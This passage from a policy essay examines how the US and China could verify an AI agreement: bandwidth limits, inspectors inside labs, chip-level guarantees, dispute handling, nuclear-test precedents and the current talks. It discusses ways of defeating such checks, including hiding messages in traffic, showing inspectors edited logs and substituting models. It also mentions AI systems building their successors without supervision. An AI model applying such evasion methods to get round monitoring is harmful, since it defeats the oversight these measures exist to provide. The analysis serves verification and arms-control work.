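The strictest limit is probably too low for a busy data centre. The essay divides Google's 480 trillion tokens a month among roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which gives about 6,200 tokens, or some 20 kilobytes, per second for a rack of 100. But that is an average over all of Google's chips, including those doing other work. The DeepSeek figures that Cankaya used imply about 150,000 tokens per second for 100 chips. Even at 17 bits per token, that is 320 kilobytes per second. A limit of one megabyte per second would leave enough room for this traffic, and the gradients would still take more than 11 days to send.

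Counterintelligence officers would have less to fear from this method than from taps. The rival would learn how the owner had wired the racks and how much data they could exchange, but it would receive no hashes, and no audit computer would handle the model's weights. An inspector can see that a cable is missing without trusting a chip. The owner could plug the cables back in, but cameras could record this, and reconnecting thousands of cables would give the rival some warning.

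The method says nothing about which model is running, however, and it suits only an agreement that reserves some data centres for inference. It would also do less to slow reinforcement learning, much of which is inference. The essay therefore looks for stricter measures and finds three, any one of which would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- showing that declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation or memory;
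- wiping the memory every few minutes;
- recomputing outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could hide anything.

The essay estimates that current prototypes allow a hidden share of about 1 per cent, so meeting the last threshold would require a hundredfold improvement. When the essay first appeared, no known prototype met any of the three thresholds. A later note in the essay predicts that prototypes meeting some of them will exist within months.

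### Inspectors inside the companies

Whole-lab inspection, which an AI Frontiers commentary proposed in August 2026, would need hardly any new equipment. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees and examine the machines. The companies already collect most of these records and, according to the commentary, most of the companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes.

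If a company's 5,000 employees each wrote 50 messages a day and an inspector spent ten seconds on each, reading the messages alone would take 87 inspectors working eight hours a day. AI Frontiers suggests having AI agents search the records first and pass suspicious items to people.

Inspectors could enforce rules that taps cannot, such as a ban on AI systems developing their own successors without human supervision. In a tap's records, a model writing code for a shop's website looks much like one writing code for the next training run, but an inspector could ask the team what the code was for. Inspectors could also enforce limits on post-training, the stage in which developers teach an already trained model particular skills, by checking which skills the training data targeted and measuring how much the model had improved.

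Inspection would expose far more information than taps would. The argument that spies can steal the secrets anyway is weakest for intelligence and military work run on the same chips.

Inspectors would help an agency that doubted the other side's honesty, because they can follow up a suspicion on the spot. But a state working with a company could keep a forbidden project off the company's chat system and show the inspectors edited logs. Handing over a hash of the logs every day would stop the company from rewriting them later, but not from leaving things out in the first place. Whole-lab inspection would therefore work better against a company that cheated alone than against a state.

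A country could try a version of this at home first. Leicht and Singer say that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to models, logs and internal communications. The trial would show how many people the work takes and how much they miss, without giving foreigners access.

### Rules built into the chip

Taps and inspectors can only reveal a violation, but a chip with built-in rules could block it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe such a design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Its main components are a "guarantee processor", which checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

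In the most robust version, the guarantee processor sits in the data path, for instance in the chip's network card. To enforce a limit on training, the guarantee processors across a cluster could count the operations in a run and stop it at the threshold. The rules could change later only if enough of the parties named in advance approved the update.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the chip's owner is willing to cheat openly. If the owner will cheat only in secret, the enclosure just has to show that somebody has opened it. Against an owner who will cheat openly, it has to disable the chip permanently before the owner can bypass the rules.

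Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add these functions to all the leading chip designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, it would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Adding a device to existing chips would be faster, and new firmware (the built-in code that runs a chip's basic functions) would be faster still. For example, firmware could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence from its manufacturer or a regulator. However, firmware has to rely on the chips' existing security, which is limited.

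If the system worked as intended, a rival would learn only whether the chips had followed the rules. But both states would have to trust a complicated chip, and the tap designers have tried to avoid requiring that. Petrie and Aarne want anyone to be able to examine the design, but publishing it would not prove that the factory followed it. China's complaints about the H20 suggest that it would probably object to an American chip that a foreign authority could switch off.

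The United States would have the same problem with Chinese-made chips, which are becoming more important. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced American chips it can buy under licence, while it builds up its own production (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

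| Measure | What the rival learns | What it does | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and recomputation | hashes, timing, audit verdicts | checks declared work in detail | months for a demonstration, perhaps years for a full system |
| Limits on bandwidth | wiring and maximum data rates | blocks ordinary large training runs | about a year |
| Whole-lab inspection | most of what a company knows | reveals research plans and rule-breaking by staff | as soon as both governments agree |
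| Rules built into new chips | whether the chips followed the rules | can stop forbidden work | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

None of these measures can find hidden chips. If two governments wanted to stop large training runs within a year but keep existing AI services, bandwidth limits would be the easiest measure for their agencies to accept, because they expose little and an inspector can check them by eye. Edge taps could follow once the gateway device was ready. A ban on automated AI research would be much harder to enforce with these measures and would probably require at least some inspectors inside the companies.

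### What would the two states have to settle?

The parties would have to agree on the rule first, because it determines the equipment. Amodo asks governments and companies which claims they most need to check, since some tools can check only one. Checking a promise that certain chips do only inference might require little more than bandwidth limits, while checking a promise to run only approved models requires recomputation.

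An agreement would have to specify which sites count and who is responsible for each. A threshold based on the number of chips would not settle responsibility. If a Chinese company rented 20,000 chips in Malaysia from a Singapore-based firm, China could answer for the company, but only Malaysia could let inspectors into the building. If the agreement covered only data centres on American and Chinese soil, either country's companies could move forbidden work abroad. The United States already treats such rentals as a loophole. According to AsiaOne, its latest chip restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

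The two sides would have to agree on who installs and guards the equipment, and each will want to handle the parts itself. For simple parts, they could share the job by choosing at random. The Verifier might deliver 20 identical splitters, and the Prover would install one picked at random and cut up the other 19 to inspect them. If the Verifier had tampered with one splitter, the Prover would have a 95 per cent chance of cutting it up. This works only for parts that a laboratory can examine completely, so it would help with splitters but not with processors. The two sides would also have to decide who controls the power supply and the cameras, and how quickly inspectors may enter after an alarm.

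**Who rules on disputes.** Under New START, the United States and Russia discussed complaints in a joint commission, but no judge could rule on them. Such a commission works only if both sides attend. Russia called off a meeting planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. A neutral panel could reach a decision without the accused state's agreement, but its members would have to see some of the secrets that the hashes are meant to protect. The two parties to an AI agreement might give the panel a narrow task, such as deciding whether the Prover had supplied the data behind a challenged hash by the deadline.

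A fixed scale of responses to violations would leave less to argue about in a crisis. A missing record might lead to more frequent audits, and a confirmed undeclared training run might lead to the shutdown of an agreed number of chips. The two governments would also have to decide when the other side could resume its own development after a violation, and whether it had to prove the violation first. An intelligence agency that expects warnings to come late would want its government to have the right to resume on strong suspicion. But that right would also give a government that no longer wanted the agreement an easy excuse to leave.

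### Practising before there is a treaty

Rivals can develop such a system before they agree to use it, as they did with nuclear test monitoring. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect underground explosions by sharing seismic measurements. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part, 20 years before a treaty banning all nuclear tests was adopted.

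The group ran three large trials. In 1984, the participating countries exchanged brief measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings as well. From January 1995, stations sent data to an experimental international data centre near Washington. Diplomats negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could therefore base its monitoring network on one that was already operating. This technical work made a ban easier to check, but the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

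Amodo mentions two other models, Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment. Project Vela was an American research programme, begun in 1959, on how to detect nuclear explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists took their own instruments to each other's test sites and measured an explosion at each. The experiment is closer to what a foreign tap would require, because each country let a rival's equipment into one of its most secret places. It helped the two governments agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

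AI developers are moving too fast for a 20-year programme. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical work. The consortium IFP proposes would be American, so it would resemble Project Vela more than the Geneva group. The November paper by Shih, Song and colleagues is a joint effort, but it compares methods and does not test equipment.

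The two countries could run a first joint trial without exposing any secrets. They could set up one rack in a third country and run a freely available model on it. Each team could then hide messages in the traffic or substitute another model while the other team tried to detect it. This would give both sides their first figures on false alarms and missed violations from equipment they had tested together.

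An AI trial would face two problems that the seismologists did not. The seismologists could practise on thousands of earthquakes, whereas an AI trial would have to stage its own violations. Each team would also be tempted to save its best attacks for real use, because showing them would reveal what its intelligence agencies could do. An agency might therefore still distrust equipment that had passed every test.

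### Where do the talks stand?

The US and Chinese governments now have a forum that could organise such trials, but their public statements about it concern general risks and warnings of incidents, not verification. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that China announced an AI dialogue after the Beijing summit in May 2026 and that the United States made no similar statement. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks.

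Later that month the two presidents agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up the channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese announcement, which calls it the "AI Dialogue".

By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not list this topic. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. A trial on a freely available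 model would meet that condition.

The Trump administration wants to talk without accepting international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, he said they had agreed to work out joint AI safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). A verification agreement between two states doesn't require a global regulator, so it could be consistent with both Kratsios's position and Trump's announcement. But it would still limit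 American companies, and Leicht said in September that Trump had shown no interest in slowing development.

China's position is also mixed. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for China and the United States to cooperate on safety. But in September the Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call to slow development as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's fear that the United States wants to hold back its economy, and thinks the position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which did little to ease that fear. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

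### Who could negotiate the details?

On the American side, according to Asia Society, CAISI has the most experience of testing frontier models but cannot order companies to do anything. In April, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024, but it tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Bessent has the president's backing to lead the talks, but his department has little background in AI and few staff to spare.

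China's foreign ministry can represent the country but cannot give orders to the bodies that control AI policy, data centres and security. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, the National Development and Reform Commission plans data centres, and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes rather than a government agency, though some of the institutes test models.

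Asia Society therefore expects a process of at least one or two years that leads to several limited arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty. These would probably begin with dangers both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The talks could take as long as some designers think the equipment would take, so a technical group that waited for the talks to end could double the delay.

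Intelligence agencies have their own reason to support the talks. Former US officials argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's AI advances and weaknesses, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Chinese agencies will presumably expect to learn the same things about the US, and worry about what the talks reveal about China.

Asia Society doubts that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified American networks, should take part at the start. That makes sense while the two sides are discussing incident warnings. But the NSA would probably be one of the agencies judging whether a Chinese-made tap was safe. If it joined only after the negotiators had chosen the equipment, it could reject a design they had spent two years agreeing on.
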